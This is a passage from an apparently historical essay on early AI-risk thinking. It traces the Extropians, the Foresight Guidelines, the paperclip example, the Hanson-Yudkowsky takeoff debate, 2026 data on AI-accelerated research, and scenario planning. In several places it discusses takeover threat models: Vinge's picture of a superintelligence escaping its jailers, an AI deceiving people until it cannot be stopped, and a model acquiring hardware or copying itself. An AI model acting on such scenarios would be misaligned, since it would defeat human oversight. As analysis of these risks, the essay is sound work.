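Bostrom also thanked Leslie, and other parts of the paper come from Leslie's work. Leslie's 1996 survey covered physics experiments that go wrong, asteroids and natural plagues, as well as the doomsday argument, which Bostrom used as indirect evidence about the size of the risk. Leslie had also mentioned nanotechnology and intelligent computers, but only briefly. Bostrom's ranking, with nanotechnology at the top, looks much closer to the Extropians' views than to Leslie's.

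Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this a subjective opinion. Leslie had put the chance of extinction at about 30% over the next five centuries. Bostrom had read Leslie, so the two figures are not independent, and Bostrom's covers more kinds of disaster with no time limit. Neither man had a way to calculate the probability. But Bostrom's paper did establish a category of existential disaster, which let people who worried about engineered viruses and people who worried about AI see themselves as working on the same problem.

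### The Foresight Guidelines

Foresight tried to prevent the danger by writing rules for its own field. It held a workshop on research policy in 1999 with its sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, and published the resulting Guidelines in June 2000. The Foresight Institute wrote that developers would have new responsibilities and that accepting them was "not optional", but the Guidelines were voluntary.

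The Guidelines prohibited building a replicator that could copy itself in an uncontrolled natural environment. Replicators were to depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, and to carry their blueprints in encrypted form, so that a copying error would scramble the plan instead of producing a mutant. The 2004 version recast the Guidelines as self-assessment scorecards. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) was the sixth draft. Nobody has built a free-living replicator, so the rules have never been tested in practice.

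Some later AI rules look very similar. The Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017 after a conference in California, call for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves. More recently, AI companies have tested whether their models can copy themselves to new machines without help. This resemblance alone doesn't show that the later work drew on Foresight's. Both groups also had an older example to follow. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA, and the Foresight Guidelines cite the American rules on gene-splicing that resulted.

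The Singularity Institute's Guidelines on Friendly AI, for which *Creating Friendly AI* served as background, provide a closer link. They followed Foresight's by about a year and were also called guidelines. Drexler, Foresight's chairman, supplied an endorsement in which he credited the institute with starting work on one of the largest gaps in people's understanding of the future. The two groups were therefore in contact when the AI guidelines appeared, though that does not prove that one set of guidelines came from the other.

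In Hibbard (2003), *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that the AI guidelines left out the political process. The same criticism applies to Foresight's guidelines. Yudkowsky had predicted that any rules Congress enforced would be "completely unworkable", and thought that the most advanced projects would tend towards safety without them. But voluntary rules bind people who are already careful, while Drexler and Bostrom both worried most about people who mean harm, who have no reason to follow such rules or fill in a scorecard.

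Foresight later turned to AI itself. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Foresight's Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, discusses all of these dangers together and looks for decentralised ways to reduce them. It opens with James Madison on why governments need controls, an argument that would have appealed to the libertarians of 1997 more than Bostrom's idea of a world government did.

### What carries over from nanotechnology to AI

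The comparison with self-copying machines applies only partly to AI. Anyone who has an AI model's files can copy them much faster than Drexler's assembler could copy itself. But a copy does nothing until it runs on a computer, and the most capable models need specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Drexler's replicator would make its own hardware from the materials around it, while an escaped AI would have to buy, borrow or steal its hardware, which gives people some chance to notice. People who expect a runaway in AI mostly expect it to come from self-improvement, and the calculation about 68 billion machines can't be used to estimate how fast that would go.

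The claim that one accident is enough to cause human extinction follows almost directly from the idea of gray goo, since a single surviving particle can start replicating again. AI systems have had many accidents, which people corrected afterwards. The claim holds for AI only above some threshold, where a system is capable enough to prevent people from correcting the accident. There are serious arguments that such a threshold exists, but they concern a machine's goals and abilities, and the nanotechnology case doesn't support them. Yudkowsky liked a line from the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle, that a person who seals a pressure suit carelessly just once will die. A reader of *Raised in Technophilia* replied that suits should therefore be designed to be hard to seal carelessly.

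It also matters whether smaller accidents would come first. Another reader, Lara Foster, thought a nanotechnology accident would more likely poison a water supply, kill several thousand people and bring in strict regulation. She found a self-improving AI more dangerous, because it might seem to be acting in people's interest until it was too intelligent to stop. Her argument depends on the AI deceiving people, which goo cannot do, and it is a better reason to fear AI than anything in the comparison with goo.

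The belief that attack beats defence transfers least well to AI. The Extropians based it on physical facts, chiefly that nuclear weapons can destroy anything people know how to build. In most uses of AI, neither side has a fixed advantage. A system that can find a flaw in a program for a thief can also find it for the owner, and the result depends on who looks first and how quickly the owner fixes it. For biological weapons, attack may well have the advantage. In arguments about an AI that takes over, the attacker wins because it is more intelligent, so den Otter's comparison to gods and monkeys is more relevant.

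The assumption that whoever gets the technology first can take everything seems to have carried over from nanotechnology to AI with little examination. In 1997 Bostrom and Yudkowsky assumed it because they thought nanotechnology might subdue an enemy within days. Similar claims about the first superintelligence need their own justification. Sometimes that justification is nanotechnology again, because in several of Yudkowsky's later scenarios an AI wins by inventing it. Anyone who doubts that Drexler's machines could be built should find those scenarios less likely too.

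### The danger that did not arrive

No nanotechnological war happened by 2015, and as of December 2026 nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, let alone a replicator that could live in the open. Some chemists had said that nobody would. In *The End of the World*, a web page of readings, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers took the general threat seriously but pointed to articles that Richard Smalley and George Whitesides published in *Scientific American* in September 2001. Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that a machine's fingers would be too fat and too sticky to place atoms one by one. Drexler replied that his designs did not need such fingers. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that factories would not need free-living replicators, so someone would have to build gray goo on purpose.

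On one reading, this should make people trust the AI warnings less. Clever people went from "physics allows it" to "it will probably kill us within fifteen years", and few of them asked how long the engineering would take. Feynman and Forste did ask, and they were right. The mistake could also have been dangerous, because it was Yudkowsky's reason for trying to build a self-improving AI quickly and, on his own later view, without adequate safeguards. If he had had the money and the ability, a false alarm about nanotechnology might have led to an AI disaster. This example should trouble anyone who now wants to rush a dangerous AI project to beat a worse one.

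On the other reading, the forecasters were wrong mainly about the date. Bostrom's first point was only that somebody would eventually develop nanotechnology if research continued. His 2019 "vulnerable world hypothesis", which Nielsen (2023) discusses, makes the general claim without relying on a particular technology. Nanotechnology was still a topic when Open Philanthropy (2015) interviewed Bostrom about catastrophic risks. The list's members did better on AI. Tim Tyler, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay in 2008, expected AI to come first because a mind needs far fewer kinds of component than a body. In a recent discussion of the searchable archive, one veteran of the list remarked that self-improving AI, once hypothetical, now has examples that at least technically qualify. People can test today's AI systems for dangerous behaviour, which was impossible with replicators because none existed.

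Survival is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. Suppose a forecaster in 1999 gave assemblers a 90% chance of arriving by 2015, and a 70% chance of causing extinction if they did. People would then be alive in 37% of possible futures, 10% without assemblers and 27% with them, so only about a quarter of survivors would find that there were no assemblers. A sceptic who gave assemblers a 5% chance of arriving, and the same chance of causing extinction, would expect about 98% of survivors to find none. The absence of assemblers therefore favours the sceptic by between three and four to one. Without the correction for futures that nobody survives, the ratio would be more than nine to one. Philosophers disagree about whether to make this correction. Either way, the absence of assemblers is evidence against the forecast date, and much weaker evidence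 against the claim that such machines would be dangerous.

The first reading seems right about nanotechnology and about the habit of trusting dates based on analogies. It is a weaker objection to present worries about AI, which no longer depend on a technology that has not been built. It still applies to any scenario in which an AI must first invent Drexler's machines to win.

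## Superintelligence pictured as one mind with its own goals

An AI could win by inventing Drexler's machines only if it were so far ahead that nobody could stop it from using them. Many people in early AI safety pictured superintelligence as one such system, which improves itself, quickly outpaces every rival and then pursues its own goal. Its makers would have to get that goal right beforehand, because nobody could correct it later.

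The picture combines four premises:

- There is a single system, so one mind decides what happens.
- The system gains a sudden lead, too fast for anyone to copy it or respond.
- It has a fixed goal, which it pursues consistently and protects from interference.
- It has an explicit design, meaning that people write its goal much as they write the rest of a program.

If all of these hold, safety is a single design problem that people must solve before switching the machine on. Dropping any premise changes the problem. If there are several systems, it matters how they compete and whether they can check one another. If the lead grows slowly, people can learn from their mistakes. And if nobody writes the goal, people can't check it by reading the program.

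### Machine children and locked houses

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, fondly described intelligent machines in *Mind Children* (1988) as humanity's offspring, which would inherit its culture and then outgrow it. This comparison makes losing control seem like a normal part of parenthood. His scenario, one of the best-known visions of machine successors, involved many machines and a gradual handover rather than a single system with a sudden lead. Replying to his critics in 1998, Vinge summarised it as one in which "old-style humans get the earth, but hardball competition rules elsewhere". Vinge (2005) also listed Moravec, alongside Kurzweil, among the writers who expected a soft takeoff.

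Drexler and Vinge agreed that superhuman machines were coming fairly soon but disagreed about whether people could confine them. According to Vinge, Drexler thought people could confine such machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to data, by jailers who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the jailers.

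The analogy assumes a prisoner who wants to get out. A person would, but a machine's goals depend on how people made it. The jailers can also slow the machine down or switch it off between questions. Vinge's argument about rules seems stronger. He thought that any rules strict enough to work would leave a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous kind. But a lone project with a long lead could accept a slower and safer machine. His argument therefore works best when several projects compete, which fits poorly with the picture of a single superintelligence.

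### Good by nature, then good by design

Yudkowsky wrote the most extreme version of the picture in 1998, for a discussion Hanson organised about Vinge's idea. He expected a seed AI to rewrite itself into a superintelligence, possibly in a fraction of a second. His T-shirts said "Singularity 2005", which he described as a target rather than a prediction.

He warned that an order to serve humans fails if "humans" can come to mean robots, or if "serve" can come to mean exterminate. He therefore wanted to give the AI only an interim goal of working out what is truly good. He thought that if the AI's reasoning went wrong, this goal would lose its support and the AI would stop. This version had a single system, a sudden lead and an explicit design, but the AI was supposed to find its final goal for itself.

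Vinge answered that he felt "great emotional resonance" with this, and that the feeling should make him careful. He observed that many successful ideologies had claimed that something was both good and inevitable, whether or not either claim was true.

In the same discussion, Bostrom denied that a sufficiently intelligent being would adopt a worthy purpose on its own. He expected it to have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. He later developed this into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's final goals are independent of its intelligence. His Oxford colleague Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible. This version is enough to refute the idea that a superintelligence must be good by nature, but it doesn't establish how likely a bad goal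 is, which depends on how people build the machine.

By 2001 Yudkowsky had accepted that designers were responsible for an AI's benevolence, and he called the solution Friendly AI. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he told the Extropians that a planned small "subpaper" had taken eight months and was now more than twice as long as the rest of the design paper it belonged to. The finished document, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), analysed how an AI's psychology would differ from a human's and which of those differences designers could control.

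Yudkowsky also argued that AI could be built before Friendly AI. Making an AI friendly takes understanding, but programmers with less understanding can build AI by brute force if their computers are powerful enough. Every increase in computing power would therefore make AI easier to build relative to Friendly AI.

### Park benches and paperclips

The usual illustration of this idea is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth and everyone on it into them. Bostrom used the example in a 2003 paper on the ethics of AI, and his book *Superintelligence* made it famous, but it is unclear who thought of it first. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), when several former regulars of the Extropians' list debated AI online in January 2026, Sandberg and Yudkowsky both said the example may have been theirs.

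Neither seems to have been certain, and both were recalling conversations from more than twenty years earlier. But the idea predates the paperclip example. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into "the greatest possible number of park benches". Whoever replaced the benches with paperclips was probably changing a detail in an argument that all three men already knew. Their contact is well documented, and the example may not have had a single inventor.

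Bostrom had added that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build such a machine. People have used the paperclip example to answer this in two ways. In the common reading, a factory owner asks for paperclips and the machine takes the order too far, which assumes an explicit design containing a careless instruction. Yudkowsky has since said that he instead meant an AI whose makers wanted something sensible but whose internal workings settled on a goal that nobody chose or wrote into it. This reading fits present-day AI much better.

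### Hanson's economy of many minds

On the same mailing list, Hanson argued that there would instead be many kinds of mind, including sped-up copies of human ones, and that they would trade, compete and learn from one another while the whole economy grew faster. In a September 1998 message to the list called *Singularity*, he granted that superhuman AIs might well appear eventually, but he thought it was radical to claim that they would appear within a few decades and transform the world within a few years after that.

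His main objection was to the sudden lead. Some people, he wrote, imagine a single engineer whose only job is to make itself 1% smarter, and they assume that the job stays equally hard each time. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. Suppose the engineer works at a speed proportional to its ability, and its ability first doubles after one year. What happens next depends on how quickly the work gets harder:

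| Difficulty of each further 1% | Time taken by successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 1 year, 6 months, 3 months | Runaway within two years |
| Rises in proportion to ability | 1 year, 1 year, 1 year | Steady exponential growth |
| Rises with the square of ability | 1 year, 2 years, 4 years | Growth that keeps slowing down |

Hanson thought history supported the slower cases. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made chip engineers more capable for decades, yet chips had not improved at an accelerating rate, because "While engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder." He argued that a cut in the cost of thinking should raise output once, without permanently speeding up its growth. But this evidence comes from people with better tools, so it is a weaker guide to a world in which the number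 of researchers can grow as fast as the supply of computers.

Max More, another commentator on Vinge, doubted the sudden lead because even a very fast mind would have to wait for its experiments and would need money and the cooperation of slower organisations. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Alexander Chislenko, also commenting on Vinge, pointed out that computers a million times faster, running a good model of an insect, would give people "a lot of very fast insects".

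Sandberg thought no one was likely to monopolize superintelligence, because he expected plenty of earlier research, competing groups and prototypes before anyone built it. He wrote that one owner could dominate everyone else with a technology only if no other technology could stop it. The owner would also have to be far enough ahead to prevent rival projects, able to detect them, and willing to attack even if desperate opponents might strike back irrationally. The United States had not achieved such dominance with nuclear weapons.

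The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether a superintelligence would want to rule, noting that his fellow physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president and that bacteria thrive in a world full of people. These examples are reassuring only if the machines want different things from humans. Vinge liked the comparison but replied that even if the best superintelligences preferred to live elsewhere, there might be "second and third rate superhumans" left over on Earth.

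### Tools that improve tools

Hanson and Yudkowsky took the argument further on their shared blog in late 2008. The posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" means a sudden jump in an AI's abilities. Hanson began with a fictional company called UberTool, which finds a set of tools that are useful for improving one another, secretly spends millions improving them, and plans to emerge only when it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked readers what would persuade them that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

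Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team near Stanford set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better computer tools. In San Francisco in 1968, Engelbart demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals. Hanson argued that if a head start on a self-improving technology were enough to take over the world, this team should have had a good chance. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

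Hanson then listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Shared standards and information leaks keep competitors close together, while designs that depend on a few crucial choices spread them apart. After Hanson reworded one sentence, Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list. He added one he called "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its own further work, and he thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson was not sure he understood the term.

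Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly agreed about which factors matter but disagreed about how much they matter. Engelbart's failure is weaker evidence than Hanson made it, because Engelbart's tools helped people think but did not think for them. Yudkowsky had the harder case to make, since nobody had yet seen a machine improve itself in the way he described.

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes another alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, in which each service has limited time and resources and stops when its task is done. Some of the tasks are part of AI research, such as designing or testing a network, so AI could speed up its own development, as in Good's intelligence explosion, without any one machine having the goal of improving itself. The main objection is that customers may prefer one general agent that handles a whole project over a set of services that somebody has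 to coordinate, so a developer who sells such an agent may beat one who doesn't.

### Trained models and rival companies

As of late 2026, the premise of explicit design has held up worst. Developers train modern AI models instead of writing their minds directly. They first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning, in which they reward the behaviour they want. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this later stage teaches a model to write code and solve science problems, and to be helpful, honest and harmless. Developers choose the training, but they can't look up which goals it produced.

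Vinge came close to predicting this in his 1998 replies. He suggested that if engineers began using "non-deterministic, biological approaches" to get good performance from very powerful hardware, the singularity was probably on its way, and that in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. Hinton and his students published their object-recognition network fourteen years later, in 2012.

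According to Mindplex, Yudkowsky now considers Friendly AI a failed project because nobody can inspect the inner workings of present models. His 2001 warning that brute force would make AI easier to build than Friendly AI has held up well. His early worry that a machine might misunderstand the word "serve" has not held up well, because training on human writing gives models a good grasp of what people mean. The harder problem is whether a model that understands its instructions will follow them.

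The evidence on fixed goals is mixed. Present-day models take on a different task for each user, and their developers can retrain them if they behave badly, so they are not much like a machine with one purpose. But people can still correct all the models they have examined, and the old argument was about a machine they can't correct. Kaplan cites "uncertainties about alignment" as a reason to avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight.

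Hanson and Sandberg's doubts about a single dominant system have held up so far. Several companies compete at the frontier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread on LessWrong, uses recent benchmark scores to describe how OpenAI sped up in 2024 and overtook the others, and how Anthropic sped up in late 2025 and caught up. Information also spreads between them, sometimes on purpose. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who admitted that publishing OpenAI's internal measurements gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". UberTool would have kept such measurements secret, but Pachocki published OpenAI's to help the industry agree on safety standards, and Kaplan released Anthropic's equivalent within weeks.

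Companies also run large teams of AI agents, which neither side quite foresaw. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Such a team looks like Hanson's crowd of minds, but copies of one model share the same training and probably the same faults, so the crowd is less varied than its size suggests. The closest 1990s description may be another of Vinge's replies, where he imagined a superhuman whose deciding part is not much deeper than a person but coordinates a far more competent organisation beneath it.

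### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The premise of a sudden lead remains the most open, and it depends on whether AI research is starting to accelerate itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor. Anthropic writes that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

AI already does a good deal of the work of AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out three things for the public to track: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell's (2026) headline, *Anthropic says Claude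 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, puts "leads" in quotation marks, which seems fair, because people supervised the work and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. The rise is too steep for the rating method to explain all of it, but the exact figure deserves less trust.

Claude's judgement is improving too. At difficult points in real research sessions, it matched a human researcher's choice of next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

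AI can do a share of research work without speeding up the whole effort to match, because research also waits for experiments and computers, as More pointed out in 1998. In July METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, cited two estimates of how much AI multiplies researchers' productivity, about four times and about two times. Both came from the researchers' own impressions, and METR advised great caution. It then spent August to October inside Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup by October. The gain came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions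 on its own to the most important parts of training.

The most dramatic figure comes from OpenAI. Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly each predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The steeper line is based on only the few models released since February. Pretraining loss also leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out, so AI in general is not necessarily improving seven times as fast.

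In *gw's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026), gw also gave a more ordinary explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it fixed the problem, it applied two years of accumulated human research at once, using computing power that was already available. Nostalgebraist has a similar doubt about Anthropic. Each company seems to have had one roughly twofold speedup, at different dates, and AI agents in 2024 were too weak to have caused OpenAI's. Anthropic's may therefore have come from the same change in training methods, made later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this. Three of the four measures it examined showed strong evidence of acceleration by April, and Epoch attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering.

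METR thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025, so the real disagreement is about 2026. AI is probably now making AI research noticeably faster, perhaps by less than a factor of two, at several companies at about the same time. Yudkowsky was right that recursion would matter, and Engelbart's failure was a poor guide to it. Hanson has been right so far that a large community would share the gains. Even a twofold speedup is far slower than the fraction-of-a-second process that Yudkowsky imagined in 1998, although a process that starts slowly could speed up later.

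The next year or two of data should help tell the explanations apart. If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should start to fall more slowly once the company has used up its backlog of ideas and computers. If AI's own research is the main cause, the loss should keep falling at least as fast, and each doubling of ability should take less time than the last.

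## Scenarios, predictions and probabilities

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how fast machines would improve, but both expected events to show who was closer to the truth. The planners at Global Business Network (GBN) wrote several contrasting stories about the future and generally refused to say which was most likely. Most people who work on AI risk argue the way Hanson and Yudkowsky did, with odds, bets and forecasts. Yet one of the field's most widely read works, *AI 2027*, is a story, and it raises problems that GBN's planners faced decades earlier.

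### From nuclear war to the price of oil

Herman Kahn began writing scenarios at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. He described different ways a war with the Soviet Union might start and unfold, to show the US Air Force that some would end much less badly than others. Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, defined a scenario as an attempt to describe "a hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to a given situation. Writing a scenario makes an analyst work through details that are easy to skip in the abstract, and invented cases can help when there are few real ones. Some critics thought only a paranoid person could think up such plots. Kahn replied that planners have to consider the many ways things can go wrong, and that the scenario is "not used as a predictive device".

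In *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, Turnbull (2022) writes that Pierre Wack, the head of planning at Shell's French company, met Kahn in California in 1965. Wack's first scenarios described four possible futures for France, depending on whether natural gas was plentiful and whether the government opened up the oil market. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) judged them nearly useless because they only restated uncertainties managers already knew about.

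Wack concluded that planners must first separate what is uncertain from what is already on its way. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares about a week later. Wack's team looked for similarly predictable developments in the oil market. Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink, and Saudi Arabia was going to earn more than it could usefully spend, so neither had much reason to pump as much as the West wanted. The team decided that a sharp rise in prices was close to certain, with only its date, its size and people's reactions still uncertain.

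### The method as GBN taught it

Peter Schwartz learned the method at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) and at Shell, and made it popular with *The Art of the Long View* (1991). In simplified form, it goes like this:

1. Start with a decision that somebody has to make.
2. List the driving forces that will affect how it turns out, such as technology, money, law and public opinion.
3. Set aside the forces whose direction is already clear. Of the rest, pick the two that are both most important and most uncertain.
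4. Cross those two to get four futures, and write a story with a memorable name for each.
5. Try out the decision in all four, looking for choices that work reasonably well in every one. Planners call these robust.
6. List early signs that would show which story is coming true.

Suppose a government has to decide whether to set up a permanent office for testing AI models. Some things are already settled. Nobody can recall the models people have downloaded, and most of the data centres now under construction will open. The two big uncertainties might be whether AI progress keeps speeding up and whether a few companies' models stay well ahead of those anyone can download.

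| | A few companies stay far ahead | Downloadable models catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Progress speeds up | "Locked Rooms": the office is useful only if it can test systems inside the companies before release | "Open Season": criminals and hospitals get powerful models in the same week, and the office works mostly on defences |
| Progress slows down | "The Power Company": a few firms sell a dependable service, and the office does routine audits | "The Spreadsheet": AI becomes ordinary software, and existing regulators can handle it |

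A small team of skilled testers would be useful in at least three of these futures and easy to reassign in the fourth, so hiring one is a fairly robust choice. A law requiring companies to hold a licence would help mainly in "Locked Rooms", so the government might draft it and wait. An obvious early sign is how many months the best downloadable model trails the best private one.

### Why the planners refused to give odds

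In *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (2009), Stephen Millett, who spent decades writing scenarios for companies and governments, collected planners' reasons for rejecting probabilities. Their main worry was that managers would plan only for the scenario with the highest probability, although an unlikely one might contain the greatest threat. They also thought that numbers suggested a precision nobody had. And teams could usually agree on which scenarios were plausible but hardly ever on how probable they were.

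Wack wanted Shell's managers to stop trusting the company's planning system, which projected its business six years ahead. He thought forecasts were dangerous because they were usually right and failed only when conditions changed and people needed them most. Napier Collyns, the Shell veteran who helped found GBN, remembered Wack calling probability analysis "an enemy to thinking".

Some scenario planners disagreed and did use probabilities. Ian Wilson's team at General Electric attached rough probabilities to its scenarios in 1971, though Wilson gave this up after moving to SRI. At the Battelle research institute, Millett used software that handled up to 24 factors. Experts estimated how likely each outcome was and how it would affect the others, and the software calculated which combinations came up most often. Millett argued that managers never really treat all scenarios equally but drift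 towards the one they like, and that having to state odds makes them explain why. He was defending the method he sold, but his argument seems right.

Telling people to treat four scenarios as equally likely assigns each one a probability of 25%. Suppose the licensing law would cost $50 million and prevent $400 million of damage, but only in "Locked Rooms". At 25% the expected benefit is $100 million, so the law is worth passing, but at 10% it is $40 million, which is less than the law would cost. When no robust choice exists, somebody has to estimate the odds, and a planner who won't do it leaves the estimate to the most forceful person in the meeting.

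### What the scenarios achieved

GBN owed much of its reputation to the story that Wack's scenarios had prepared Shell for the 1973 oil crisis. Wack's own account is more modest. His team told Shell's directors in September 1972 to expect a disruption in 1975, when an agreement on prices was due for renegotiation, but it came two years early. He also admitted that no more than a third of Shell's main decision-making centres had acted on the scenarios in the following months.

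Michael Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist just after the crisis began, remembers other weaknesses. Jefferson (2022) reports in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* that the highest oil price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. A year later the price was above $11. Jefferson says his own guess had been $10 to $12, but he was recalling it fifty years later. The early scenarios had also encouraged Shell to buy half of a nuclear reactor business in 1973, and Shell later concluded that the reactors could not make money.

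Shell was not the only oil company to foresee trouble. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021) mentions a BP study that predicted limits on supply, and Turnbull found that several oil companies had warned governments. Andersson also argues that Shell used its scenarios to persuade managers, governments and the public that the world would go on needing big oil companies. If so, Shell meant the scenarios partly to influence the future they described.

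The historian Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, traces the legend of Wack the visionary to the business press of the late 1980s. Collyns suggested Wack as a subject to a publisher, who commissioned an article from Art Kleiner, a former *Whole Earth* editor. GBN reprinted the article for its clients, and Kleiner then ghost-wrote *The Art of the Long View*. Fosbrook doubts that the scenarios made much difference to Shell's strategy. Turnbull, who has read Wack's papers, thinks the scenarios affected the company and shaped the British government's response to the crisis. The evidence suggests that Shell's planners were right about the direction of events but wrong about the date and the price, and that GBN's circle later exaggerated their foresight.

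The other famous success is the scenario exercise at Mont Fleur, a conference centre near Stellenbosch. Twenty-two South Africans with very different politics met there in 1991 and 1992, before the country's first free election. Adam Kahane of Shell led the meetings, and GBN published the four scenarios they produced. In "Ostrich" the white government avoids a real settlement, and in "Lame Duck" the transition drags on under a weak coalition. In "Icarus" a popular new government spends too much and the economy crashes. In "Flight of the Flamingos" everyone rises slowly together.

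Admirers believe that "Icarus" turned the African National Congress towards careful budgets. The participants included Trevor Manuel, later finance minister, and Tito Mboweni, later head of the central bank, so the scenario certainly reached future policymakers. But the party's leaders were also under pressure from lenders, investors and local business, and the Soviet Union had just collapsed. The political economist Patrick Bond, in *Elite Transition* (2000), treats scenario exercises as one way business drew the party away from redistribution. On that view, the meetings may have worked as a form of persuasion.

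### The Long Boom

In July 1997 Schwartz and Peter Leyden published "The Long Boom" in *Wired*. They presented it as a scenario, a history of the years 1980 to 2020 in which computers, biotechnology, nanotechnology and clean energy make the world rich and peaceful. But GBN's method called for several scenarios, and they wrote only one. They also told readers that the boom had already started, so most people read it as a forecast.

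"The Long Boom" did poorly as a forecast of growth. Schwartz and Leyden hoped the world economy would eventually double every dozen years, or grow by about 6% a year. It grew at about half that rate and roughly doubled between 1997 and 2020, whereas 6% growth would have nearly quadrupled it. Their scenario also had astronauts landing on Mars in 2020. They were right that the internet would reach almost everywhere, and extreme poverty fell by about two-thirds. Fosbrook points out that GBN failed to foresee the technology crash of 2000, although technology was central to the scenario.

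Beside the article was a list of ten things that could spoil the boom. It has aged better.

| What could go wrong (1997) | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| A new cold war between China and the United States | Largely happened, with a trade war from 2018 and limits on chip exports from 2022 |
| New technology fails to raise productivity | Partly: American productivity grew quickly until about 2004, then slowed |
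| Russia becomes a kleptocracy or threatens Europe | Happened: Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022 |
| European integration stalls | Partly: the European Union expanded eastwards, but Britain left |
| Climate change disrupts the food supply | The climate has warmed, but without a food crisis on the scale they described |
| Crime and terrorism make people pull back | Partly: the attacks of September 2001 had this effect, while crime fell in many rich countries |
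| Pollution causes a surge in cancer | Did not happen |
| Energy prices soar | Happened at times, as in 2008 and 2022 |
| A plague kills 200 million people | A pandemic came in 2020 and killed perhaps a tenth as many |
| A social backlash stops progress | Partly: voters in several countries turned against trade and immigration |

It is hard to give Schwartz and Leyden much credit for foresight, though their list of ten spoilers looks impressive. They put no dates or odds on any of the ten, and the items are broad enough that several were likely to come true in some form over thirty years. They also didn't work the dangers into the story, and they gave readers no help in judging whether to expect the boom or the spoilers, the question that mattered most to anyone with money to invest.

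### Betting on ideas

The Extropians dealt with the same uncertainty by asking people to estimate probabilities and, preferably, bet on them. Hanson described "idea futures" in their magazine *Extropy* in the early 1990s. A bank takes a dollar and issues two tickets, one that pays a dollar if a claim turns out to be true by a certain date and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. People then trade the tickets. If the first ticket sells for 30 cents, the price implies a probability of about 30%. Someone with good reason to think the true figure is 50% can expect to make 20 cents by buying it, and the purchase pushes the price up. People therefore profit from revealing what they know and lose money by bluffing.

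This looked eccentric to outsiders. The Observer's *The Tommorow People* (1995) called Hanson "chief among the thinkers" in a magazine that also covered time travel and wormholes. Enthusiasts in Canada ran a version on the web with play money. The Pentagon's research agency later paid for a market on events in the Middle East, but cancelled it in 2003 after senators accused the agency of letting people gamble on terrorism.

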